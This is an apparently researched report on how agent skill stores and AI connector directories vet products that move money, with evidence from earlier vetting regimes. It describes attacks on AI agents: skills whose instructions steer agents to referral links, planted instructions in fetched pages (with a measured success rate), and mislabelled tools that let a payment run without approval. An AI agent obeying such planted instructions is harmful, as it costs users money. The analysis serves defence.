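OpenClaw announced malware scanning on 7 February, six days after Koi published its findings. It sends each skill to VirusTotal, which collects results from dozens of antivirus programs and adds a language model's review. OpenClaw said it would automatically approve skills rated benign, add a warning to suspicious ones, and block downloads of malicious ones. It also promised to rescan every skill daily.

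Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service popular with traders. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the February campaign but delivered different malware. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

Another of the five contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had exposed that skill publicly in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 didn't report how many skills it had examined, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these five.

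In June OpenClaw moved its checks ahead of publication. A language model now gives each skill a verdict based on the results of several scanners and the publisher's history. Each skill also has a "Skill Card" listing who published it, what it can do and where it came from. OpenClaw says it verifies these details itself and doesn't copy them from the publisher's description.

Anyone can still publish on ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Users can report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it or ban its publisher. Software also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. It can send a warning and later act against the account without waiting for a person.

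Publisher checks are still much weaker than MQL5's passport requirement. Makers of software packages can link their releases to a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and ClawHub verifies the repository. This makes it harder for a thief with a stolen password to publish a fake update. But the check doesn't establish who owns the repository, so it would do little to help a robbed user find anyone to sue.

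The scanners have changed too. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists ClawHub's own analysis, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent as the parts of the audit that users see. VirusTotal was on the list in May but no longer is, though it may still run in the background. ClawHub also sensibly rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't currently inspect them.

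### Harmful instructions in ordinary language

When OpenClaw introduced scanning, it acknowledged that a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match a virus signature. An antivirus program can recognise a known malicious file anywhere, but whether an instruction is harmful depends partly on the skill that contains it. For example, "Send the latest bank statement to this address" is a useful feature in a bookkeeping skill and theft in a weather skill. To tell them apart, a scanner has to work out what the skill is for, what the user has agreed to and who owns the address.

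Koc and colleagues reported that SkillSpector found signs of data leaving the computer in 1,196 of the skills that ClawHub judged clean (2.9%) and 996 of those it judged suspicious (3.9%). Because these signs are almost as common in skills judged clean as in those judged suspicious, they are not much use for deciding which skills to block.

Some harmful skills contain no malware. Unit 42 found one called money-radar, which offered to compare brokers, banks and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in it, which earned the publisher commissions. The advice would look impartial to the user. The publisher could change the products at any time without editing the skill, so even a daily scan of the skill's files would find nothing new. The fake trading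 app Ace Pro relied on the same weakness.

The result also depends on which agent reads the instructions. One agent may ask before running a command that another runs immediately, so a skill could pass a test with the first agent and still empty a wallet when used by the second.

### How often the scanners are wrong

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience, read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They judged 69 of the skills concerning enough for a person to look into. The table shows the results, weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the researchers drew their sample.

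| Scanner | Problem skills it flagged | Acceptable skills it flagged | Flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Code and text patterns | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

Even the best scanner missed about four in ten problem skills. The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for any serious concern about privacy, money or the integrity of the user's data, so these figures don't measure missed malware. The sample of 276 included only skills unchanged since March, so the rates may be different for newer ones.

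Xiong and Zhang found that at least one of three scanners had flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Blocking every flagged skill would remove 39% of the total, including many good ones, while blocking only those that all three had flagged would remove only 446. It would be better to use the flags to decide which skills people should read first. Two people spending ten minutes on each skill could read all 24,148 in about a year, starting with those that touch wallets or brokerage accounts.

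VirusTotal does better on outright malware. Koc and colleagues found that it had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. These figures somewhat overstate VirusTotal's accuracy, because the language model that makes the final judgment is shown VirusTotal's result first. In 50 of the 206 cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

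ClawHub's users provide little extra protection. In June, fewer than 2% of listings had a comment, and 78% had neither a comment nor a star. Moderation that relies on user complaints, as on the MQL5 Market, would therefore probably fail on ClawHub.

### Before and after scanning

The malicious share fell from 12% in Koi's audit to 0.3% in ClawHub's own review four months later, in May. One gang's campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for most of the difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Deleting the campaign's skills from Koi's list would therefore have brought the share down to about its May level, so the drop is weak evidence that scanning worked.

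Scanning may well have stopped the gang from coming back in the same numbers. A fair test would apply the same method and definition to copies of the store from before and after 7 February. That test is now harder to run because the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline sometime after 20 March. The store also stopped showing the text of users' comments.

Scanners have failed at other stores as well. In November the security company AIR found fake "improved" versions of popular coding-agent skills that installed a password stealer on Windows. One was still available on the public store skills.sh, with three security audits marked as passed, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker's original account was gone by then, but AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware.

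## What do model developers' own stores allow agents to do with money?

Anthropic and OpenAI run stores where users of Claude and ChatGPT find connectors and other add-ons. Both companies check a product before listing it, which ClawHub did not do when it opened, and both bar most products that move money. But some products are borderline cases under these bans, and a user can attach a connector that neither store lists.

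### Anthropic's ban and its exception

Anthropic's current policy bars from its directory any software that "transfers money, cryptocurrency, or other financial assets" or executes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has permitted it in writing. Its earlier policy had the same ban without the exception, though Anthropic promised to revisit the ban.

Anthropic's checklist for developers words the rule a third way, barring connectors that transfer money or other financial assets but omitting both the written exception and the words about financial transactions. Buying shares is plainly a financial transaction, but it may not be a transfer, since the customer's cash becomes stock in the same account. A developer who read only the checklist could therefore conclude that trading connectors are allowed. The checklist refers developers to the policy for the full legal text, so the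 stricter wording presumably applies.

It is unclear who can get the written permission. Anthropic tells developers that listing is free, that everyone goes through the same review and that it does not negotiate the directory's terms by default. Its partnerships team handles rare exceptions for strategic partners, whom Anthropic chooses without taking applications. If permission to move money goes through the same team, a large payments company has a much better chance of getting it than a start-up with a safer product.

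### What Anthropic looks at

A developer connects a server to Anthropic's submission portal, which reads the server's list of tools. The developer then accepts seven policy statements, one of them on financial transactions. After an automatic scan, software selects "Community" listings for closer review by staff, based on whether they are highly useful to Claude's users. Risk would be a better criterion where money is involved, because a popular note-taking connector may get a full test while an obscure one that reads bank accounts gets only the scan.

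The policy requires every developer to provide a test account with sample data, but the portal instructs developers not to enter any credentials. A reviewer emails to ask for access only if the connector goes to the closer review. So when a Community connector requires users to sign in, Anthropic probably sees the names and descriptions of the connector's tools but not what they do in a customer's account.

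Developers must also confirm that they own or control the web addresses their connector uses, but Anthropic does not ask for technical proof, such as a code placed on the developer's domain. Developers agree to maintain the connector and fix problems within "reasonable timeframes", with no deadline in days.

The most useful rule for money is Anthropic's requirement that developers put reading and changing data in separate tools and label each one. Claude can use a tool labelled read-only without asking the user, but it always asks before using one labelled destructive. Developers write the labels themselves, so Claude could run a tool labelled read-only without asking even if it also sent a payment. Staff might notice if they called the tool, but they call only the tools of connectors in the closer review.

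Anthropic's content rules bar connectors from carrying sponsored content or telling Claude to fetch instructions about its behaviour from outside sources. These rules would have excluded money-radar, the ClawHub skill that steered agents to its publisher's referral links.

### OpenAI checks again every day

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover all the add-ons, or plugins, in its directory. Plugins may not execute money transfers, crypto transfers or investment trades, and the guidelines contain no exception for written permission. Plugins may sell physical goods but not digital ones, and the buyer normally pays on the seller's own website. Plugins may not collect card details or passwords.

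OpenAI's checks before listing a plugin are stricter than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer must verify their identity as a person or a business, and prove control of the server's domain by placing a code on it. If the plugin connects to a server that requires a login, the developer must supply a working test account. The developer also gives reviewers five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. OpenAI's sample submission, for an imaginary note-taking plugin, includes "Transfer $100 to another account" as a request the plugin should refuse.

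OpenAI scans a plugin's server daily after publication. If the scan flags a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the description OpenAI approved, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. This improves on a directory where developers can change a listed connector's tools at any time.

But OpenAI freezes only the tool's description. The program runs on the developer's server, and the developer can change it without changing the description. A price-comparison tool could start favouring sellers who pay the developer while its name, inputs and stated purpose stayed the same, so the daily scan would have little to flag. The fake QR code scanner in Apple's store exploited the same gap.

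### Listed products near the line

Some listed products seem to do what the stores prohibit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude users could find PayBox, a wallet from the crypto payments company MoonPay, in Claude's Connectors menu. The user funds PayBox from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and Claude can then buy from any merchant that is set up to deal with agents, for example to hold a restaurant reservation. That looks very much like executing financial transactions on a user's behalf. Anthropic may have given written permission, or it may interpret its rule more narrowly than the wording suggests. But the user can lose no more than the balance in PayBox, as with a dedicated trading account.

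MoonPay's app for ChatGPT executes no trades, so it arguably satisfies the guidelines. According to BeInCrypto's *Can You Buy Crypto Inside ChatGPT?*, the user asks for a coin and an amount, and the app fills in the order. The user then moves to MoonPay's own checkout page to prove their identity, check the wallet address and pay. However, OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, dated December 2025, bar apps that "enable, allow, or facilitate purchases of digital currencies", which is what this app is for. The app went live in May 2026, so OpenAI must have made an exception, changed its mind or decided that a handover to another site doesn't count.

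Everyday shopping raises the same question. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* lists Uber, Instacart and StubHub among the consumer services with Claude connectors. An Uber ride ends with a charge to the customer's card, so either the customer has to confirm the booking in Uber's own app, or Anthropic doesn't regard an ordinary purchase as a financial transaction. Anthropic's policy doesn't define "financial transaction".

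Many finance products stay within the rules because they only read and record information. Anthropic has listed Stripe, PayPal, Square and Plaid, all of which deal in payments or bank data. According to its listing, Orla, a bookkeeping connector, cannot move money (Anthropic). A reviewer can check that claim by looking at the connector's tools. Products such as Era, a personal finance connector advertised as turning goals into "automated actions" (Era), are harder to assess because the reviewer has to find out whether an action changes a budget or sends a payment.

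Tools that create payment cards are harder still to classify. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a service that gives an agent a one-time card number once the user has approved the request. Money moves only later, when the agent enters the number on a checkout page that no store has reviewed. A rule that covers only what a connector itself does could therefore allow the tool, although its only use is to pay for things. Treating card creation as a payment would be safer.

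### Attaching a broker by its address

Anthropic's ban applies only to connectors in its directory. Anyone who has a connector's address, including users on the free plan, can add it to Claude as a custom connector. Robinhood's trading service, which is not in the directory, connects to Claude this way. Custom and listed connectors run on the same infrastructure, so orders placed through either work the same way.

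Anthropic describes the two routes as complementary. A company can list a connector with safe settings and give its enterprise customers a separate address for a version with more permissions. Nothing technical would stop a broker from offering ordinary customers a listed connector that fetches prices and an unlisted one that trades.

Custom connectors are also easy to add. A company can put a link on its website that opens Claude's form with the connector's name and address already filled in. Claude warns that the details came from an external link, and the user has to confirm them. The link saves an honest broker's customers some typing, but a fraudster could enter "Robinhood" as the name with a different address, and the user would have to spot the wrong address. Users have some protection because Claude never suggests custom connectors during a chat, although it can suggest any listed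 one.

If a connector's maker changes the address behind its store listing, existing users stay connected to the old address, and Claude starts to show their connector as a custom one. Anthropic describes this as routine, and usually it will be, but people who chose the connector because it was listed may keep using a server that the listing no longer covers.

As written, OpenAI's ban is broader. Its developer terms count a custom connector created in ChatGPT's developer mode as an app, and they bar apps from initiating or facilitating investment transactions. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* still applies the developer terms to custom apps. Yet Robinhood publishes instructions for connecting ChatGPT to its trading service. OpenAI may have agreed to this, or it may not enforce the rule. The developer terms bind whoever creates the app, so read literally, they could put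 a customer in breach for following Robinhood's instructions.

Closing the gap completely would probably do little good. Robinhood accepts any agent that supports MCP, so if Claude and ChatGPT refused to connect to it, some customers would move to agents whose makers check nothing. People who write their own connectors would also lose out. Claude could instead take the more modest step of recognising connectors that can spend money. It receives the list of tools when a user connects a server, and a tool for placing orders is easy to identify from its description unless a dishonest developer has disguised it. Claude could then show a specific warning, or require approval of every order unless the user turned that off.

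### OpenAI's own agent goes shopping

OpenAI restricts what outside plugins can do with money but is giving its own agents more freedom. It launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026, and they are now available to paying subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. On 13 November it added a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets an agent pay without seeing the card's details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet is open only to subscribers in the US.

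The agent finds the product and prepares the purchase. Steele (2026) explained in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user then reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The merchant gets a token instead of the card number, so a hacked merchant can't leak the number, which the agent never had either.

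OpenAI has both a safety reason and a commercial one for treating its own agent differently from plugins. It designs the agent's approval screen, so it knows what the user saw before paying, which it can't know about a plugin's checkout page. But OpenAI also competes for users' attention with the sellers it sets rules for. A plugin that sells shoes must send the buyer to the seller's website, while a Dot can finish the purchase without the user leaving ChatGPT.

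Dots may also be able to spend money without using the wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords since 2 December. A Dot signed in to a broker's website, or to a shop that already holds the user's card, might be able to place an order there without the wallet's security check, unless OpenAI blocks it in some other way. OpenAI's terms treat payment through the wallet as one of several cases and make the user responsible for all of them.

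Users probably won't have to approve every payment for long. OpenAI told Steele's readers that it expects users to be able to delegate more over time. Under a deal announced in June, OpenAI and Visa plan to let users set spending caps and limit agents to certain merchants, so that users don't have to check out by hand each time, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Stripe also plans to let users decide when an agent may pay without asking. Robinhood, by contrast, turned approvals on by default for the agents inside its own app.

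| Route to the money | What the agent may do | Limits | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector in Anthropic's directory | No transfers or financial transactions without written permission | Claude asks before using tools labelled destructive | Automatic scan; staff test some |
| Plugin in OpenAI's directory | No transfers or trades; can help sell physical goods | Buyer normally pays on the seller's site | Automatic checks and a review team, then daily scans |
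| Custom connector in Claude | Whatever the outside service allows | The service's own, plus any tools the user blocks | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Custom connector in ChatGPT | The terms bar transfers and investments | The service's own | OpenAI may review it but need not |
| OpenAI's Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Purchases, in the US | User approves each one | OpenAI, which also makes the agent |

### Why one review tells a store so little

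A robot on the MQL5 Market is a fixed file, so it does what it did in the tester if it gets the same prices. An agent built on a language model differs in several ways, even if its maker is honest.

The model that uses a plugin can change after the plugin passes review. All Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, less than a day after OpenAI had delayed that model's planned successor over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). When OpenAI replaces the model, every plugin in its directory will take requests from a model that did not exist when reviewers tested the plugin. The daily scan of the developer's server will find nothing new, because the developer will have changed nothing.

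The model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a handful of successful tests proves little. An agent that gets one request in ten wrong has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing all eight of OpenAI's test cases, and one that gets one in a hundred wrong has a 92% chance. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a reviewer would need about 300 tests without a failure. That number assumes the tests resemble what users will ask, but in OpenAI's process the developer writes the tests.

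A connector also contains no trading strategy to review. A trading robot's code determines when it buys, but a connector that places orders accepts "buy $100 of this stock" and "sell everything" equally well, and the user and the model decide which to send. A reviewer can confirm that the connector sends the order it receives, but harm usually comes from the choice of order, which is made after the review.

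Finally, the agent can be misled by what it reads. Both stores forbid hidden instructions in a connector's descriptions, and a scan can look for those, but it can't examine a headline or product page that the connector will fetch next month. If each planted instruction worked independently at the 14% rate that Wang and Saxena measured, at least one of five attempts would succeed 53% of the time. An attacker may need fewer attempts, because anyone can privately test wordings on the same public model until one works, then publish it where agents will read it.

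The rate for the model behind Dots may be much lower than for the small model that Wang and Saxena used. But someone would have to measure it again for each new model, with the tools and permissions that customers use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such a measurement in its published listing requirements.

### Many users, one model

If thousands of people use agents built on the same model, those agents share its weaknesses. Randomness in the model's answers does little to protect the market, even if it keeps the agents from all doing the same thing.

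Suppose 20,000 agents running on the same model read a false story that a small company is about to be bought, and each has a 60% chance of buying its shares. No user can predict what their own agent will do, but about 12,000 agents will buy, and the number will almost always fall within 140 of that. If each has a $2,000 account and commits $1,600 of it, the share that Wang and Saxena observed, they place $19 million of orders. That would barely matter for a large company, but if the small company's shares normally trade $2 million a day, it is more than nine days' worth of buying, and whoever planted the story can sell their shares to the agents.

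Real customers' trades would be more spread out than this, because customers give their agents different instructions, check the news at different times and hold different stocks, and some have to approve each trade. People also rush to buy on rumours without any help from AI. A shared model makes the rush faster and lets an attacker rehearse on the same model that will make the decision. This kind of herding is still mostly theoretical, and 20,000 agents watching one small stock would be a large share of the roughly 200,000 Robinhood customers who had agents this autumn.

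A store can't do much about a false story that reaches many trading agents, because there may be nothing wrong with any of the connectors. A broker sees only its own customers. The model's developer is in the best position to notice, since the same story passes through its systems thousands of times within minutes. It could warn users or pause trading tools while it checked the story, though it would then be deciding for everyone who trades with its model which news is true.

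### Making up for a weak review

Stores could repeat their tests, most obviously when the model changes. An automatic run of 300 test purchases on a dummy account would take little effort and would catch a new model that had started to confuse dollars with shares. It would be less good at catching manipulation, because attackers change their wording. OpenAI's daily scans show that frequent checks are practical, though they would be more useful if they also tried out the tools.

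Another response is to pin the version, so that an agent keeps using the exact model that reviewers tested until someone approves a new one. The review then stays valid for longer, and a customer's agent doesn't suddenly behave differently. But pinning preserves the model's weaknesses, so an attacker who finds wording that works can keep using it, even if it might fail against a newer model. Pinning also doesn't stop the connector's server from changing. It suits a strategy tool that reads only prices better than an agent that reads the open web.

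Narrow permissions are more valuable than either of these because they don't depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic requires separate tools for reading and writing, so a user can keep the reading tools and block the writing ones. But if a connector doesn't specify the permissions it needs, Claude requests whatever the service's login system publishes, which Anthropic acknowledges may be broader than necessary. For a connector to a financial account, it would be better to refuse the connection until the developer specifies the permissions.

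Approval of each payment works well for shopping, because the user can see that a pair of shoes is the wrong size or that the total is $900. It works less well for trades, where a bad order looks much like a good one. In Stripe's system, the agent writes the explanation that the user reads before approving. An agent that has been misled will give a convincing reason for the payment, because its explanation relies on the same false information. Stripe can tie the card to an amount, a currency and a merchant, so the agent can't spend more or pay someone else after approval. A user who reads only those details and ignores the explanation is probably safer.

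It can also be hard to verify who is paying. A broker has to accept whatever name an MCP client gives, and a merchant may not be able to tell a customer's agent from a bot with a stolen card. A registry could solve this by giving each approved agent a secret key to sign its requests, so that the other side can check the signature. The card networks are building competing schemes to identify agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, these include Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, whose partners include Microsoft, Stripe and Shopify. Merchants have a reason to take part, since OpenAI warns that their websites may accidentally block its agents and their fraud systems may reject legitimate purchases.

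Banks should benefit too. Fortune (2026) reported that banks worry customers will deny having authorised an agent's purchases. A signed request would show which agent made a purchase, but the bank would also need a record of the approval to tell whether the customer had asked for it.

The open MCP Registry also lists connectors, but a listing there doesn't put a connector in Anthropic's directory for Claude. The registry requires developers to prove that they control their domain. Anthropic's directory doesn't require this, but Anthropic scans the connectors it lists. Requiring both checks for any connector that handles money would take little effort.

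Identity is a limited safeguard, because an agent that buys on a false headline or follows a foolish instruction from its owner can still have a valid signature. Registration helps mainly after something goes wrong, when a merchant or broker can refuse the agent everywhere at once. India's exchanges can already do this with their identifier for each algorithm. Knowing which model each agent runs on would help detect herding. If 12,000 buy orders for a small stock came from agents on one model, an exchange would have good reason to halt trading and look for the story behind them.

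## Which vetting practices have reduced harm?

A check reduces harm if customers lose less with it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers need loss figures from before and after the check began, both for customers it covered and for similar customers it didn't.

Suppose one country makes brokers vet trading robots, and the average user's yearly loss falls from $400 to $300. In a neighbouring country without the rule, the loss falls from $400 to $320 because markets are calmer that year. The rule saves about $20 per user, although someone who looked at only the first country would credit it with $100.

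Counts of blocked products can't show which vetting practices have reduced harm. Google told a UK parliamentary committee that it had prevented adverts linking to more than 4,000 websites on the warning list of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. It added that the vast majority of those sites had never been live on its platforms.

No published study appears to apply the better test to AI agents that trade or make payments. The closest evidence comes from older products.

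### The 2010 cap on borrowing

In October 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, limited how much ordinary currency traders could borrow from their brokers, capping leverage at 50:1 for major currency pairs and 20:1 for the rest. At 50:1, a trader with $1,000 can hold a $50,000 position. European regulators set no limit at the time, and brokers there almost always offered more than 50:1.

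Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should retail investors' leverage be limited?*, used European traders as a comparison group for US traders. Their data came from a social network that copied members' trades directly from their brokers, so members could not hide bad results. The main sample covered 1,193 US and 1,479 European traders from May 2010 to April 2011. The two groups were similar in age and experience, and their daily trading rose and fell together before the leverage cap.

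The cap on borrowing reduced monthly trading volume by 23%. The US traders who borrowed most had been losing an average of 44% of their money each month, and the cap reduced that loss by about 18 percentage points. It had no significant effect on traders who borrowed little. This is evidence that the cap caused the change, because a general improvement in the market would probably have helped them too.

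The heavy borrowers still did very badly. A $1,000 account that loses 44% a month falls to $176 after three months, and one that loses 26% a month falls to $405.

Heimer and Simsek estimate that currency traders lost less mainly because they traded less. Returns before trading costs hardly changed, so traders had not become better at predicting currencies. A currency broker earns the gap between its buying and selling prices, and the customer pays this on the whole position, including the borrowed part. If the gap is 0.02%, a customer who trades $1,000 at 100:1 pays $20 each time they open and close a position, which is 2% of their own money. At 50:1 they pay $10.

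The CFTC had first proposed a stricter 10:1 limit in January 2010. The proposal got attention in the industry but had no significant effect on how much people traded, borrowed or lost. Heimer and Simsek take this as a sign that warnings do less than limits. But a regulator's proposal is a fairly remote kind of warning, and a message on the screen just before a trade might work better.

Brokers bore much of the cost of the cap. Spare capital at brokers with retail currency customers fell by about 25% relative to other CFTC-regulated firms. Nearly 25 such brokers were registered when the rules began, and only four remained when Heimer and Simsek wrote, though they could only conjecture that the cap hastened the decline. The prices brokers charged customers did not get worse. A broker that earns more when customers trade more has little reason to introduce such a cap voluntarily.

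The study has some weaknesses. The traders had chosen to join a social network for traders, and half of them appear in the data for four months or less. Some brokers imposed the cap early and at least one large broker imposed it months late, so the study probably underestimates the cap's effect. The results are also averages of percentage returns, in which a $200 account may count as much as a $20,000 account, so they don't show how much money the cap saved in total.

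Currency trading at 50:1 leverage is also far riskier than buying shares with cash, so the 40% figure would not apply to a typical Robinhood agent account. The figure is more relevant to agents that trade futures, as Webull allows, or that borrow from the broker.

### Phone apps from different sources

The best evidence on checks of the software itself comes from Android phones, whose owners can install apps from Google Play, other stores or websites. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) analysed records from 12 million phones that ran one security company's antivirus product between June and September 2019. It counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it.

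| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted apps per 1,000 installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 6 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 32 |
| Websites | Under 0.1% | Not given | 38 |

The install shares in the table suggest that an install from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Other stores' share of unwanted installs was 1.8 times their share of all installs, while Google Play's was about 0.8 times. The last column shows a gap of about five times, but that figure may be an average across stores that gives small, bad ones as much weight as large ones.

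Amazon's and Vivo's app stores were almost as safe as Google Play, but users of some other leading stores were up to 19 times as likely to get an unwanted app. This suggests that how a store is run matters more than whether it is the phone's official one.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to vetting. Someone who looks for a free copy of a paid game on an obscure site takes a risk that most Google Play users never take, and might install more bad apps from Google Play as well. Google also checks developers, scans apps and removes bad ones later, and the data can't separate the effects of these practices. Kotzias and colleagues could identify the source of only about a quarter of the installs.

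The number of unwanted apps also doesn't measure how much money users lost. About 60% of the unwanted files were nuisance software, such as programs that show abusive advertising, and the rest were malware. A fake trading app like SBI-INT might not set off any antivirus program, yet it could cost one victim more than a thousand advertising apps cost their users.

Kotzias and colleagues also found two ways for developers and apps to survive removal. One developer distributed its apps through at least six Google Play accounts, so if Google closed one, the others could keep running. Another 4.8% of unwanted installs came from restoring a backup, presumably often when someone bought a new phone. A backup can restore an app even after the store has delisted it.

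### Proof of authorisation for financial adverts

In September 2021, Google began requiring companies that advertise financial services to people in the UK to show that the FCA had authorised them or that they qualified for an exemption. Google announced the rule in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*. According to MoneySavingExpert (2021), the rule did not at first cover adverts for cryptocurrencies and debt services, although Google applied other checks to them. Apple makes the same kind of check when it asks a trading app for a licence.

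In *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*, Google credits the rule with a "pronounced decline" in reports of adverts for financial scams but gives no figures. Google also told a parliamentary inquiry that the rule had reduced its revenue, as reported in National Technology News' *Google says financial ad crackdown has impacted revenue*. This gives the claim some indirect support, because the rule must have kept out some paying advertisers. Those advertisers may have included honest small firms as well as fraudsters, and Google's representative told the inquiry that the rule could affect smaller businesses.

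The rule did not stop the problem. Seers (2024) reported that in October 2024, three years after the rule began, the FCA complained of aggressive sponsored promotions by unauthorised firms, particularly on TikTok and in paid Google adverts. Both accounts could be true, since scam adverts might have fallen by half and still been common enough to worry the regulator.

Some fraudsters get around a licence check by pretending to be a licensed firm. The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* lists 584 alerts about unauthorised firms and individuals in three months, of which 11%, or about 64, concerned such "clones". An advertising platform or app store that only looks up the company's name on the register would let a clone in. It also has to check that the applicant works for that company, for example by writing to the address on the register.

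National fraud totals can't establish whether the rule reduced harm. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, put losses at over £1.3 billion in 2021, up from £1.26 billion in 2020, but the rule was in force for less than four months of 2021 and covered only one of the ways fraudsters reach victims. Later totals are just as hard to interpret, because banks have also had to repay many victims of payment fraud since October 2024.

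Google could produce much better evidence fairly cheaply by comparing reports of scam adverts in countries that already had the policy with reports in countries still waiting for it. By late 2022 it had extended the policy to ten more countries, including Australia, India, Brazil and Germany. The comparison would be possible if the starting dates differed. It would be close to Heimer and Simsek's study, but would still measure reports rather than losses.

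### The 3Commas leak

3Commas sells bots that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. To use one, a customer creates an API key at the exchange, chooses what the key may do, and gives it to 3Commas. An API key works like a password for programs. At Binance, the largest exchange, a key can let outside software view a wallet, trade, or deposit and withdraw money (Binance, 2018). A customer who allows trading but blocks withdrawals might reasonably think the money is safe from theft.

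On 20 October 2022, thieves used API keys linked to 3Commas to make unauthorised trades in an obscure token, DMG, at the exchange FTX. 3Commas blamed fake websites that had tricked its customers, according to The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited*. FTX promised the victims $6 million but called this a "one time thing", according to Blockworks' *FTX To Reimburse $6M to 3Commas Phishing Attack Victims*. More customers complained in November, but on 11 December 3Commas still dismissed talk of a leak as false rumours.

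On 28 December an anonymous person published a batch of the keys. 3Commas confirmed that they were real and asked the exchanges to revoke every key connected to its service. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) reported that the leaker had published all 100,000 stolen keys, while ForkLog's *API-Key Leaks and Exchange Inaction* (2023) reported that the leaker had published 10,000 and promised to publish the rest.

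The fullest count of losses comes from HAPI, a crypto security project that shared its analysis with ForkLog. By 10 January 2023 it had verified that 86 people in 32 countries had lost $27.3 million. Individual losses ranged from about $500 to $5.9 million, and six people who each lost over $1 million accounted for two-thirds of the total. Binance customers lost about $23.5 million of the total.

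The true total was probably higher. HAPI thought thousands of people might have been affected. None of the 86 victims it counted was an FTX customer, so the $6 million FTX promised its own customers appears to be additional.

The thieves didn't need permission to withdraw. Suppose a thief buys a million units of an obscure token at one cent each, offers them for sale at 50 cents, and uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them all. The victim has paid $500,000 for tokens worth about $10,000, and the money goes to the thief's own account, where the thief can withdraw it. In HAPI's example, the thieves took 43 bitcoin from an account worth 50.

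Any connection that allows trading but not withdrawals has this weakness, including Robinhood's. A dedicated account would have limited each loss to that account's balance. An exchange could also refuse orders priced far from the latest trade, but HAPI found that the thieves also traded back and forth. That can push up the latest price before the victim's account buys. A limit on how much one key can trade in a day would be harder to get around.

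3Commas was an official partner of both Binance and FTX, but a representative of HAPI complained that 3Commas had not had a single public audit in five years. The exchanges may have checked it privately, but either way, customers could easily have taken the partnerships as a sign that it was safe.

Faster action could also have reduced losses. HAPI counted four thefts worth $470,000 in October and 24 victims with losses of $14.9 million in November, which leaves about $12 million for later thefts. HAPI believes Binance knew of the problem by November. If HAPI's dates are right, revoking all the 3Commas keys at the end of that month would have prevented over two-fifths of the losses it counted.

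### What the exchanges changed

Binance had already tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. From July 2021, a new key that worked from any internet address lost its permission to trade after 30 days unless the customer renewed it, according to Binance's *Updates to API Key Permission Rules (2021-07-08)* (2021). Older keys were exempt until their owners edited them. HAPI found that thieves had used some keys from 2019 and 2020, so the exemption did some harm, but about 78% of the stolen keys dated from 2022. Making keys expire quickly would have reduced the number thieves could still use, but not by enough.

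After the leak, exchanges limited where keys could be used. OKX (2023) announced on 4 January that keys that could trade or withdraw would expire after 14 days without use unless customers tied them to specific IP addresses. From 30 January, ordinary Binance keys without such a restriction could only read data. Cryptohopper, a bot maker, complained in *Binance API Key Changes* that Binance had given it only six days' notice. It then published a list of its servers' addresses for customers to copy into Binance.

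With an address restriction, an exchange accepts orders only from the bot company's servers, so a thief can't use a stolen key from their own computer. Former 3Commas developers told HAPI that an insider could have leaked the keys. The restriction would have stopped an insider who only copied the keys, but not a thief who controlled the company's servers.

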